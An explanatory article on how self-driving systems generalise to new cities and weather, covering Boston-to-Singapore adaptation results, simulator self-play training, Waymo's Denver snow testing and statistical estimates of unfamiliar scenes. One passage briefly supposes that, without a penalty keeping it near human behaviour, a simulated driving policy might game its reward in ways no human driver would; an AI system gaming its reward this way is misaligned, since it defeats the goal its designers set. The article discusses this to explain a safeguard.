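Moving a driving system to another city can change the roads, the rules and the habits of other drivers at once. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a planner only on drives in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It also tried test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself during use without access to the correct answers.

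| Test area | Path error | With adaptation | Collision rate | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

Adaptation removed only 10 to 36 percent of the extra path error. Many published results would not reveal this error. The widely used nuScenes dataset comes from the same two cities, and *CityGen* (2026) points out that researchers usually train and test models on both.

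Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, had much more success with a simulator. These university researchers started with a model that had learned from human drivers in Boston. They gave it a lane-level map of Singapore, along with speed limits and traffic density, but no recordings of local driving. Copies of the model then drove among one another on the simulated streets. Each copy gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training maximised

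reward − λ × (departure from the Boston model's behaviour)

where λ sets how strongly the model holds on to its old habits. Without the second term, it might find a way to collect points that no human driver would use. With it, the model keeps what it learned in Boston unless the new streets require something else.

The share of simulated trips in Singapore that reached their destination rose from 42 to over 90 percent. The driving also became more like that of local drivers, with its realism score rising from 0.68 to about 0.77. Recordings of human driving in Singapore were used only to measure this.

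The trips lasted nine seconds. The simulator supplied the positions of nearby vehicles and the layout of the road, so the model did not have to recognise unfamiliar signs and vehicles through a camera. The model had also trained on Singapore's map. The result is evidence that a company may not need local demonstrations, but it does not show that a car can drive in a new city without any local preparation.

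According to Wang and colleagues, work by the British company Wayve shows that large foundation models can drive in a new city without local training if the city is similar enough to those in the training data. Wayve still had to collect local demonstrations where traffic patterns were distinctly different. Wang and colleagues describe collecting local demonstrations and then training further as the current practice for expanding to new cities.

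Collecting local data may become cheaper if a model can learn from every vehicle a test car passes. In its scaling study, Waymo trained models only on the movements of other road users, then had them predict the path of the recording car. Ten miles of such data were as useful for training as two to three miles that included the recording car's own path. All the data came from Waymo's cars, so it is uncertain how well the method would work with recordings from other sources.

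### Snow in Denver

Waymo opened its service in Denver in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions in late November, and that the company had designed its new Ojai taxis to cope better with bad weather.

Self-driving car companies usually expand in stages. They map the area and test the car there with a specialist behind the wheel who takes over when necessary. Engineers replay the difficult moments in simulation to see what the car would have done without help. If the results meet the company's targets, it removes the specialist and opens the service to employees or a limited group of passengers, often in a small area and mild weather. The company then widens the operating domain as evidence accumulates.

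Starting this process in September lets the cars drive in dry weather before the first heavy snow. Engineers can then compare the two conditions on the same streets, which is useful because snow affects both sensing and braking.

Cars are also hard to test thoroughly in snow because there are few snowy days. Fifty supervised cars each driving 100 miles a day on 30 snowy days would cover 150,000 miles in a winter. Even if none of them had a serious failure, the rule of three would put the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at 20 per million miles. Human drivers might have only a few injury crashes per million miles, so a winter of testing without a serious failure could not show that the cars were as safe.

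Simulation can supply some of the conditions missing from training data. Waymo has used its world model to generate scenes of light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a snow-covered tropical street. But realistic images of snow do not show how much grip the tyres have, so engineers also need measurements from real winter roads.

A limited release can reduce the risk further. A car that needs 48 metres to brake from 50 km/h on packed snow needs about 17 metres from 30 km/h. A company might therefore begin with light snow on slow streets and suspend the service when the forecast is worse. Releasing in stages can still miss problems. Waymo's cars entered closed motorway lanes after more than a year of motorway rides with employees and guests.

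### General skill or a larger set of familiar conditions

Developers can add scenes that a self-driving car handles poorly, such as closed lanes, to its training data by recording them on the road or generating them. A car that handles closed lanes after this training may have learned what a closure means, or it may have learned only what closures usually look like.

A better experiment would withhold the whole class. Engineers would remove every closed lane from the recorded and generated data, apply the new method to what remains, and then test the car on closures. They would need three failure rates on the same test: F₀ before the new method, F₁ after it, and F* for a model that had trained on closures. The share of the benefit that carried over is

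(F₀ − F₁) / (F₀ − F*)

If the failure rates are 60, 35 and 10 percent, half the benefit carried over. A fraction near zero would mean that the method helps only with the scenes it adds, while one near 1 would mean that the car hardly needed to train on closures. As in Fail2Drive, the test should include matching routes where the car should continue normally.

*CityGen* sets up a comparison of this kind for cities. It tests two models in Boston, one trained only in Singapore and the other trained in both cities. For a class of scene, the closest comparison is the RoG-DAgger experiment with blocked roads, but there is no result for a model trained on blocked roads, so the share that carried over is unknown.

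Withholding a class from training is harder when a model has learned from much of the internet. Alpamayo's developers could keep whole regions out of their driving data, but they would struggle to prove that its pretrained base had never processed a photograph of a closed lane. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing something for the test, such as a new type of barrier with its own meaning, and explaining it to the model once. If the car then responded correctly, as a person could, prior exposure would be unlikely to account for its success.

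### When a large familiar set may be enough

A taxi company might reply that its passengers need only a low risk of injury, which a system could achieve by having already encountered nearly everything that happens on its streets. The general skill would then be of scientific interest only.

The risk has two parts:

injury rate = rate in familiar scenes + (rate of unfamiliar scenes × chance that one causes an injury)

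The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a rough idea of how often something new will turn up. If a fleet has recorded *N* scenes, and N₁ kinds of scene have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next scene is of a new kind is about N₁/N. With 10 million scenes and 500 kinds that occurred once, that chance is about 1 in 20,000. A car that meets one scene per mile would then meet about 50 new kinds per million miles.

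Suppose a driverless car service meets 50 unfamiliar scenes per million miles, 2 percent of which cause an injury, and familiar scenes cause another 0.5 injuries per million miles. The total would be 0.5 + 50 × 0.02 = 1.5 injuries per million miles. In an area where human drivers cause 3, the service would have half the human rate, even if the cars had no general skill. The company could lower its rate further by recording more rare scenes or by making the cars slow down when they detect something odd.

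The reply is strong for a fixed area that changes slowly. It is weaker for a company that keeps moving into new cities and climates, because the count of rare scenes from its old areas doesn't apply there. A power cut or an earthquake can also put every car in the same new situation on the same day.

Engineers' estimate of how often their cars will meet something new also depends on how they divide scenes into kinds. If they count every closed lane as one kind, but the model treats widely spaced cones at night as a separate kind, their estimate will be too low. They can find the right categories only by testing where the model fails.
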